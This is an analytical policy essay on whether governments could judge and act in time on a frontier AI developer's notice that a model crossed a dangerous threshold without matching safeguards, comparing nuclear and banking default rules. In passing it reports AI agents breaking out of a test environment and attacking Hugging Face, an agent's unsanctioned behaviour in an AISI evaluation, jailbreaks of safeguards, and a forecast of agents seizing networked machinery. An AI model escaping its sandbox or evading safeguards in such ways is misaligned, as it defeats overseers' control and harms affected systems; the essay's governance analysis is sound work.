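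The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. When an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security has begun or is about to occur, ministers can make temporary regulations that prohibit specified activities or confiscate property. In principle, they could stop a training run in London. They would have to show that the need was urgent and that existing law might be insufficient, and the regulations would lapse unless Parliament approved them within seven days. The government did not use these powers even in the COVID-19 pandemic, so it is unlikely to use them over one company's unfinished safeguards.

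### Which authority is "appropriate"

Google says it will aim to inform "appropriate government authorities" about certain unmitigated risks. Suppose Google DeepMind staff in London train a model on servers in Iowa, colleagues in California use it for research, and Google plans to sell it in France three months later. The model has crossed a threshold, and its weights are protected at one level below what Google recommends.

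Britain has jurisdiction over the people who built the model but no ordinary power to stop them. California can enforce SB 53 against Google, which has its headquarters there. However, Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply beyond the state's borders, and SB 53 has no express rule on this. The state's authority over the research in California is clearer than its authority over the training in Iowa. New York's Act would not apply, because none of this happens in New York.

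The US government has a stronger connection because the weights are in the United States, and the London staff might need a licence to receive them if the Commerce Department put the model under export control. Federal agencies could also help Google defend its network against a foreign state, which may be more useful than an order. The Commission has the best formal powers, but it probably cannot use them until the model launches in France.

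"Appropriate" could therefore mean the authority best able to understand the danger or the one best able to act. The British institute is a reasonable choice under the first meaning. Under the second, Google should write to the US government now and to the EU before the launch. The Seoul commitments also support writing to the US government, because they refer to a company's home government.

Google could avoid choosing by writing to all of them, though American rules might prevent foreign governments from testing the model. The June letter restricted access by foreign nationals anywhere, so its terms would have excluded testers at the British institute who were not American citizens or permanent residents. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished federal framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Google could still write to the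 British government about the missing safeguards, but British officials might be unable to test the model themselves.

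## Whether officials could judge a notice and respond in time

An agency with full legal power over a dangerous model would still need someone whose job is to open the notice, a secure way to handle it, staff who can test the developer's claims, access to the model, a prepared set of responses, and leaders willing to use them. No government appears to have had all six in 2026.

### Receiving the notice and keeping it secret

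California has a clear place for developers to send notices. The web page of Cal OES's cybersecurity unit, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, covers both SB 53 submissions and the unit's exchange of information with other states, so an urgent notice would probably reach people who are used to reports of hacking. In the European Union, a developer would write to the AI Office.

The US government has no single office for receiving such a notice. Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) notes that the president's June order on frontier models gave tasks to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The senator wrote to two other officials, the national cyber director and the White House science director, about a sixth possible recipient, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation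 (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. Anthropic's old promise to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" would have let it choose any of the six, and sending a notice to the wrong one could delay the response by days.

Officials would have to keep secret any notice about badly guarded weights, but official letters leak. On Friday 26 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about restrictions on two of its models. By Saturday, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) was quoting the letter. Either side could have shown it to the reporters.

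An agency that tests the model must secure its testing as well as the developer's letter, because giving officials deep access to a dangerous model creates another place where the model could get out of control. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its own routine hacking evaluations. On 1 October, AISI described the security changes it had since made and the work that remained.

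### Staff, money and access

| Body | Money per year | Staff | Access to an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | $10–15 million, depending on the source | No permanent director | If the developer agrees |
| AISI (UK) | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff | If the developer agrees |
| AI Office (EU) | – | More than 125 in 2025, in all roles | If the developer agrees; the Commission can demand access only to models on the EU market |
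| Cal OES | $618,000 proposed for SB 53 | Two positions proposed for SB 53, plus a science adviser | If the developer agrees |

A useful notice would contain two claims: that the model has a dangerous ability, and that the developer lacks the matching safeguards. Government testers have shown they can check the first claim and part of the second. CAISI and AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment.

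Testers would have to examine buildings, networks and staff vetting to check how well the developer protects the weights. The people best qualified to do that probably work for intelligence agencies such as the NSA, so CAISI or Cal OES would need their help to judge a notice about security.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, warns that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. The framework would have CAISI develop these methods later, together with the companies whose models it would evaluate. An official and a developer could therefore run different tests on the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold.

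CAISI is in a weak position to settle such disputes. The Associated Press reported in November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A new director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute now doubles as acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the White House had recently asked its staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will politicise the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. (The centre now has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

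Other sources report a somewhat larger budget for CAISI. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts it at $15 million and considers that too little for the work the administration has assigned to the centre. *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), from CAISI's parent institute, NIST, shows a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. The centre has support in both the White House and Congress. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed at a hearing in January that CAISI could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

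The British institute, AISI, is far better equipped, with priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources and staff who include researchers from leading laboratories. But it still depends on developers for access to their models. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic turned AISI away in September when it sought to test Claude Mythos 5.1. The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers behind it, but its 125 staff include lawyers, economists and administrators, so the number who could run a test is much smaller.

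#### What Cal OES has to work with

Cal OES is a large agency with almost no staff assigned to frontier AI. The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 gave it $3 billion and 1,914 positions. Two of those positions and $618,000 were for SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The SB 53 money was for setting up channels for developers and the public to send reports, and the agenda does not mention any testing. The state's Department of Justice, which enforces the law, was to get eight positions and $2.2 million.

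Since June 2026 the agency has also had an AI science adviser, Michael Chen, placed there by the California Council on Science and Technology. Chen previously worked at METR, where he advised developers on their safety frameworks. *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (Friedrich, 2026) describes his job as covering critical safety incidents, cyber defence, and the risks of models that developers use internally, including sabotage and automated research. An unresolved crossing in an unreleased model would fall within this work, but he is one person and his role is to advise.

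Chen also co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53. It describes an approach in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose their evidence, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues say that how California triages information about incidents is one of the early choices that will shape its handling of risk for years. They also say that the state must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Two officials and an adviser could sort a handful of reports but could not independently verify the claims of every frontier developer.

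With so few staff, Cal OES would have to prioritize notices, and it makes sense to start with those where waiting would remove options. Lawfare points out that policymakers may have no way to fix problems once a developer has released a model openly. A notice from a company about to publish its model's weights should therefore come before one from a company that has locked a more capable model in an isolated network. To do this, officials would need to know what the developer plans to do next, and SB 53's incident form has no question about that.

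Outside help will take time to arrive. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that the criteria for independent verification organisations under SB 813 are due in May 2027, and that the register of AI auditors under AB 1405 starts in 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo audits. The state also competes with developers for the same few experts. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie guide, Chen went to Cal OES, while one co-author is now at Anthropic and an advisory group member is at OpenAI.

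### What officials did when Anthropic warned them

Anthropic gave the US government an early warning in April 2026 about its model Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding software flaws that the company considered a wide release too risky. Through Project Glasswing, it shared the model only with selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic briefed senior officials before the launch, including some at CISA, on how the model could help with both attack and defence. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* describes a call between officials and the heads of seven technology companies, citing CNBC's anonymous sources.

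This briefing concerned a dangerous capability but not an unresolved crossing, because Anthropic was already restricting access as a safeguard. Many officials responded by asking to use the model. On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that several agencies wanted to join the programme and that the White House budget office had told them it was looking into the matter. Their interest was reasonable, since the Energy and Treasury departments help protect the electric grid and the financial system, and they could use the model to find weaknesses in both.

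The policy response took longer and was less steady. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called for developers to prove models safe before release, as drug companies must. By that evening the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had walked this back, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*. The president signed his order on voluntary testing on 2 June, roughly two months after the briefings.

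Ten days later the Commerce Department acted much faster. Its letter restricting Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version with more safeguards for general use, reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had found that other public models could do the same thing. The statement also says that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

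Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the jailbreak minor, and officials may have known more than they told the company. Still, the government had already had a chance to examine these safeguards when it reversed course within days of the release. The push for the letter reportedly came from outside government. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

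Senior Anthropic executives then met Lutnick and other officials. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government before the first clearance. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for releases, and "to inform the U.S. government of any malicious activity". Anthropic made this promise to inform four months after dropping its old one, but the new promise concerns what users do with the models and would not clearly cover a safeguard that Anthropic had failed to build.

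In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, starting with partners the government had approved. The government can evidently get a company to stage a release within days. Staging a release would help little if the danger came from a model still in training.

### Plans made in advance

Two studies from 2024 set out what a better-prepared government might do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) assesses whether the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three emergencies: a powerful model escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It identifies gaps and draws on counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also must prepare without knowing exactly what the threat will be.

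Milder versions of two of these scenarios have since occurred. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, and the Fable dispute was about users getting around safeguards, though for hacking instead of biology. In both cases another company seems to have raised the alarm: Hugging Face in July and, reportedly, Amazon in June.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a central coordinator for early warnings. Developers and others who found evidence of dangerous capabilities would send it to the coordinator, which would pass the important reports to agencies and companies able to prepare defences. In April 2026 Anthropic did much of this coordination itself, and by June about 200 firms had access to Mythos through its programme. The programme gave defenders a head start, but a company with commercial interests chose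 which defenders to include. A coordinator within government could also have told agencies from the start whether they were allowed to take part.

The federal government is somewhat less prepared than when those papers appeared, because Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements. Just Security describes the June episode as improvisation. Wingrove and Metz report that Anthropic and the government had begun working on a framework for similar situations, which suggests neither side had one when the letter arrived. California has gained a reporting channel since 2024, but Cal OES was still writing its standard procedures in August.

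A useful plan for responding to a developer that cannot protect its model weights would at least name the network defenders officials could send, the experts who could inspect the company's security, and the person with authority to call on them. Officials could prepare this plan before any notice arrived, and it would not require agreement on how to measure a model's abilities.

### Official timetables and model releases

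| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department partly clears Mythos 5 after blocking it | 14 days |
| Commerce Department lifts all the controls | 18 days |
| California publishes the recommendations that Newsom ordered | 61 days |
| White House finalises the voluntary tests that the June order called for | About 9 weeks |
| A new California law based on the recommendations takes effect in the ordinary way | At least 13 months |

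The date for the voluntary tests comes from *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The last row reflects Moses's point that California bills usually take effect the following January. Legislators could move faster with an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or through the budget.

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 by September and Mythos 5.2 by November. The government finalised its tests of hacking ability about four months after the model that had made them urgent, and by then Anthropic had released a successor. A California law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 could come several model generations after that, particularly if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

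The fastest steps in the table were decisions by officials using powers they already claimed. Building the capacity to judge a model took months. Thorough testing also takes time, and Fable was tested for weeks before launch. If a developer with an unresolved crossing wants to resume training on Friday, officials who first see the model on Wednesday cannot repeat that testing in time. They would have to rely on the developer's own results, unless they or an outside evaluator already knew the model well.

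### Whether officials would want to act

Officials are less likely to act on a notice if they distrust the company that sent it. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture" strategy based on fear-mongering, and blamed it for much of the push for state regulation. When Anthropic warned about Mythos, one administration official told Axios that the company was using "fear tactics", though the official also said that the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic after declaring it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. Some officials could see a notice about a missing safeguard as another tactic in these disputes.

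The White House has been more willing to intervene in particular cases than to set standing rules. In September President Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press found that his administration had not said how it would monitor the voluntary pact. But it had blocked Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit one of its models. Both interventions involved hacking and models that the companies had released or were about to release, so they are weak evidence of what the White House would do about a laboratory that had automated its research without adequate security.

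Forceful action may also make companies less candid. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in Just Security, blamed the June order on Amodei's warnings, saying "one reaps what one sows". Another developer could conclude that it is safer to say nothing. Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* warns against both underreacting and overreacting, but considers overreaction potentially far more damaging. A government that wants early notices should answer the first ones with help and reserve orders for companies that refuse it.

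California's leaders are more openly in favour of intervention. When Governor Newsom's administration proposed emergency shutdown powers in November, he accused Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". His Government Operations secretary, Nick Maduros, said the state did not have to choose between safety and innovation. But Newsom's successor will inherit the proposals.

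Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, could also weaken the state's role. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The administration has continued to oppose state regulation in other ways, and Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes a newer bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed. It would combine incident reporting, independent audits and a federal emergency power with pre-emption limited to three functions.

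Supporters of a single national standard can reasonably argue that one capable federal agency would judge notices better than several small state offices. But the Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could displace state laws quickly, while a working federal regime would take years to build. Developers might then no longer have to report to Cal OES while CAISI still had an acting director and a budget of about $10 million.

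## Arguments for and against relying on governments, and rules that would oblige a decision

Developers and many of their critics still want governments involved when a company cannot make its own model safe, even though officials may lack the power, staff or time to respond. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. One developer cannot remove a risk that depends on what all developers do.
2. Only governments can bind all developers.
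3. Governments cannot act well without information that developers hold.
4. Therefore, a developer that cannot meet its own safeguards should tell a government.

Even if all of this is true, telling a government is enough only if the notice leads to a decision before harm occurs. US law requires something like that decision for nuclear plants and banks, and some recent proposals would do the same for AI.

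### What one developer can do alone

Google and Anthropic argue that a company's caution loses much of its value if competitors do not match it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the game in which each player does better by defecting, although all would do better by cooperating. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of faster AI development, said after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

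Some of the best evidence against this premise comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who believes in a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread to the others. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. If so, one developer can change the others' practices without any government involvement.

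In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this happens but doubts that it makes up for Anthropic also racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. Recruits may also praise a practice because they think doing so will help them get hired. Amodei now wants legislation as well as good examples.

When a model crosses a threshold, government involvement is most necessary if the danger would persist after the developer has done everything it can. If a company's agents keep escaping from their test environment, the company can stop running them without any competitor's agreement. But if its model could help a terrorist make a weapon and two competitors already sell equally capable models, withdrawing its own model achieves much less.

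### Whether governments can bind everyone

Amodei, as quoted in Lawfare, thinks AI risks call for some "actions taken by governments that bind everyone". He would limit these to collective-action problems, such as getting companies to disclose training practices that they have no commercial reason to reveal.

Companies could instead restrain themselves together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures.

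A company can abandon such a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Joint promises also raise legal problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving the matter to the industry at all. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. This supports relying on governments, but also being cautious when the leading company helps write the law.

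A bigger difficulty is that no single government can bind every developer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the two countries would probably need an agreement. The White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Either country could use it to send a warning, but it would not oblige anyone to stop.

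American rules could still have some effect abroad. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that Chinese companies copy the abilities of American models and steal American algorithms, so slower progress in the United States would slow China too. That seems plausible while the United States leads, but slowing American progress would no longer have this effect if China caught up. The premise that only governments can bind all developers is probably right, but governments would have to act together to do so.

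### Whether officials need what developers know

Public records are a poor substitute for a developer's own information. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note that a database of more than 2,000 AI harm reports covered only tangible harms from deployed systems, leaving out near misses and foreseeable risks. They want developers to report test results, dangerous capabilities and security practices, including cases where internal procedures "were not effective or were not adopted". That phrase would cover a missing safeguard, but the incident definitions in California's SB 53 do not.

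Anthropic has accepted much of this argument. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the fact that the world cannot see inside AI laboratories. It gives figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. But Amodei has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

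The main problem with the premise is that developers may also lack the information. OpenAI underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, staff at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, even with internal data.

A duty to report might also leave developers knowing less about how safe their systems are. Kolt and colleagues warn that some companies may test less rigorously if the law requires them to disclose their safety tests. They suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from reporting, and punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting.

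Evaluators who work inside the company could make governments less dependent on what it chooses to write down. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. If evaluators found the problem, officials could learn of it even if the developer had not reached a formal conclusion. The premise therefore shows that governments need access to information, and a notice from the developer is only one way to provide it.

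### Reasons not to rely on a confidential notice

#### Officials may want to use the model

A state that learns of a dangerous capability may try to use it instead of containing it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions June 2026 reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA to conduct offensive cyber operations. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose because the company would not let the military use its models to spy on Americans en masse or to run weapons that need no human operator. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own companies to resist similar pressure.

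Kolt and colleagues anticipate this danger. They want any government recipient to be independent, meaning motivated to carry out policy impartially, and to have information security, technical competence and the capacity to respond. They also suggest sharing the most sensitive information with only some agencies. This is hard to do with a notice about poorly guarded weights, because officials would probably need the NSA's help to judge it, and the NSA also conducts offensive operations.

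Withholding the notice offers little protection, however, because officials can learn about a capability from a public release or voluntary testing, and a notice does not give them the model. The objection is a reason to send the notice to a civilian body as well, so that an agency interested in using the model is not the only one that knows about it.

#### The public does not hear about it

KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, disputes the idea that the public is a wild force that experts should avoid awakening. She argues that regulating AI too little is far worse than regulating it too much. On this view, a confidential letter excludes the people who would bear the harm and could press officials to act.

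The argument for keeping notices secret is that a full notice could help an attacker. Kolt and colleagues warn that malicious actors could intercept what developers report. But this only justifies hiding the details of a weakness, and the public could still be told that a notice exists. An agency could promptly publish the developer's name and the restrictions in force, then release the rest once the developer had fixed the weakness. Publicity can also prompt other developers to check their own systems, as OpenAI's disclosure in July did.

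#### The developer may feel absolved

Once a company has written to officials, its managers may treat the danger as the government's problem. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises a related objection to having auditors review a company's argument that its model is safe. Westover writes that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling argument of this kind for a dangerously capable model, and that the pressure to continue will be large, so companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". An unanswered notice could serve the same purpose, because the company could say that officials knew and did not object.

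Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with Amodei's answer that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. That view is compatible with the legal protection Kolt and colleagues propose, if the protection is narrow. A company could not be sued merely because its notice revealed a weakness, but it could still be sued if it left the weakness in place and somebody was hurt.

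### From a notice to a decision in time

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. This is a little unfair, because the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models within days of their release. But no law required the department to decide anything, and most of the government's other steps took months.

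That may be too slow. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the world's internet-connected machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The forecast is speculative, but if it is roughly right, even a perfectly informative notice would be of little use to an agency that took a year to respond.

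Westover argues that a rule tied to dangerous models may also take effect too late. A driver who knows exactly where a cliff is should still brake early, because the brakes may take longer than expected to stop the car. Likewise, a developer that waits until its model has crossed a threshold may not have time to build the safeguards or to persuade other countries to slow down with it.

Governments can decide faster by hiring staff and preparing plans. They can also write a default rule into law, which makes the premise much easier to satisfy because legislators have already made the first decision.

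### Two industries with default rules

The two examples below are based on US rules as they stood in 2025. President Trump ordered a general revision of the nuclear rules that May, and regulators have also been revising bank capital rules, so some details may have changed.

#### A nuclear plant with a broken generator

A nuclear reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set the conditions for running it safely. The plant's owner proposes them and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves them. If the plant does not meet a condition, federal regulation 10 CFR 50.36 requires the owner to shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the specifications permit.

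In a hypothetical nuclear plant, two emergency diesel generators power the safety systems if the electricity grid fails. The NRC's model specifications for reactors designed by Westinghouse require both to be ready while the reactor is running. One fails a test at 8 a.m. on Monday.

| Time | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| Monday, 8 a.m. | Check the remaining power supplies and repair the generator; the reactor may run for up to 72 hours |
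| Thursday, 8 a.m. | Begin shutting down if the generator is still broken |
| Thursday, noon | Have told the NRC about the shutdown, if it began at 8 a.m. |
| Thursday, 2 p.m. | Have stopped the nuclear chain reaction |
| Friday, 8 p.m. | Have cooled the reactor to "cold shutdown" |
| Within 60 days | Send the NRC a written report |

Some plants have permission for longer repairs, but they follow the same sequence. No official has to decide that the reactor should stop. The owner can ask the NRC for more time, but the existing deadline applies until the NRC agrees.

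The rule also separates the duty to shut down from the duty to notify the NRC. Under 10 CFR 50.72, the plant has four hours to report that it has begun a shutdown required by its specifications. That duty does not arise if mechanics repair the generator on Wednesday. If they do not, the reactor has to stop whether or not the NRC responds.

In an emergency, staff may depart from the specifications if public safety requires it immediately and the licence offers no adequate alternative. A senior licensed operator must approve the departure, and the plant must report it within an hour.

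#### A bank that is running out of capital

The banking rule, called prompt corrective action, binds officials as well as the company. It applies when a bank runs low on capital, the owners' money and similar funds that absorb losses. Congress adopted it in 1991, after regulators had allowed many failing savings institutions to stay open while their losses grew. It appears in section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act and in regulations such as 12 CFR part 324.

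A bank might have total assets of $1.5 billion, which count as $1 billion after adjustment for risk. The rules use several ratios, and failing any one is enough.

| What the bank has left | Category | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| $75 million of total capital, or 7.5% of risk-adjusted assets (the minimum is 8%) | Undercapitalised | The bank stops paying dividends, limits its growth and submits a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days |
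| $55 million of total capital, or 5.5% (below 6%) | Significantly undercapitalised | The regulator also imposes at least one measure from a list, such as ordering the bank to raise capital or replace managers |
| $28 million of tangible equity, or 1.9% of total assets (2% or less) | Critically undercapitalised | Within 90 days, the regulator has the bank taken over, or documents with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's agreement why another action would be better |

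A bank cannot gain time by failing to produce an acceptable plan, because the regulator then treats it as significantly undercapitalised. The bank must also tell the regulator within 15 days about any event that would put it in a lower category. The regulator keeps some discretion, but it must use it by a fixed date and give reasons for leaving a critically undercapitalised bank open.

A rule that obliges a decision works only as well as the measure that triggers it. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised in March 2023, when its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Regulators closed it the next day, but its capital ratios had not required anyone to act earlier.

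### What would carry over to AI

Both rules apply to a dangerous condition even if no one has been hurt, so they would suit an unresolved crossing better than incident reporting does. Companies in both industries must also meet requirements they cannot change by themselves, whereas an AI developer can change its own safety framework.

A similar law could cover the developer that cannot protect its model's weights and wants to resume training on Friday. The developer might have 72 hours to install an interim safeguard from a regulator-approved list. If it failed, it would have to stop training and using the model, move the weights to isolated storage, and notify a named agency within four hours. Work could resume only if officials explicitly allowed it. A clause borrowed from banking law could require the agency to order a lasting remedy within 30 days or give written reasons for not ordering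 one.

The trigger is the hardest part of these rules to copy for AI. It is easy to tell whether a generator starts, and banks calculate capital under shared accounting rules. But METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration were too uncertain to settle whether it had doubled, so a law that stopped all work at exactly a doubling would lead to long disputes over whether the threshold had been reached.

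Simpler measurements also have problems. According to Kaplan, pretraining loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A developer could presumably stay within a limit on loss while making its model considerably more dangerous through reinforcement learning.

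Lawmakers could base rules more on safeguards, which are often easier to check than capabilities. An inspector can see whether a company stores a model's weights on an isolated network, but cannot easily see whether the model could replace a research team. The law could require such a network for every model above a certain size, whatever its test scores. This would impose unnecessary costs on developers of some harmless models, but a developer could not avoid the rule by disputing a test.

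Developers would also have less reason to avoid testing if a missing test counted against them. The model specifications for nuclear plants generally treat a missed test as a failure to meet the condition once a grace period has passed. Anthropic's old policy treated doubtful test results similarly.

Stopping also solves less of the problem for AI than for a reactor. A reactor in cold shutdown is much safer than a running one, though it still needs cooling. A model is just as easy to steal after its training stops, so a default rule would have to protect or delete the weights as well as halt the work.

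A stop could do more harm than wasting electricity or money. Westover, who wants AI development to slow down, concedes that safety reviews might delay it so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position. This criticism applies less to a rule that stops only developers without the required safeguards than to a general pause. Such a rule would give their better-prepared competitors an advantage, which is a good reason to build the safeguards early.

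### How current proposals compare

A proposal would help with an unresolved threshold crossing if it set a deadline, named who decides, and specified what happens to the model in the meantime. Few current proposals do all three.

#### Amodei's plan

Amodei's plan, published on 30 November 2026, has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, so they could discover well before release that it had crossed a threshold.

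The government would be able to block a model's release, internal training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. That goes further than Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which has the same title as his essay and would let the government "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models. Under that framework, developers would share details of their security with a designated agency only if it asked.

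Under the November text, as Lifland quotes it, blocking should follow "a well-defined administrative process" so that officials do not make arbitrary or secret judgements. The clause gives the decision to the government, but it does not set a deadline or specify what the developer may do in the meantime. If training could continue until the government decided, a slow process would favour the developer. Lifland expects the government's judgements to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature, but still prefers giving the government this power to trusting the companies.

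The speed limit is more precise. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. If it did not, the company could proceed when the wait ended.

However, the nuclear plant must stop its reactor when the 72 hours expire, whereas the developer may go ahead when the 60 days expire, even if a required safeguard is still missing, unless the agency has intervened. The wait also restricts only one use of the model. It would not stop a company from training a model that could design a new pathogen, or from using it for other work.

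Amodei also sees promise in blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. That is very close to a rule against unresolved crossings. If the law imposed the block automatically and officials decided only when to lift it, the block would work much like the nuclear rule.

Two analyses suggest that the wait would slow AI development only modestly. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly weaker.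 Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock estimate that this wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both figures are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. A wait can still be useful if it hardly slows progress, because it gives officials time to examine a model. The Commerce Department needed 14 days to clear Mythos 5 for some users, so 60 days might be enough for an agency that was already prepared.

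#### The employees' letter and other designs

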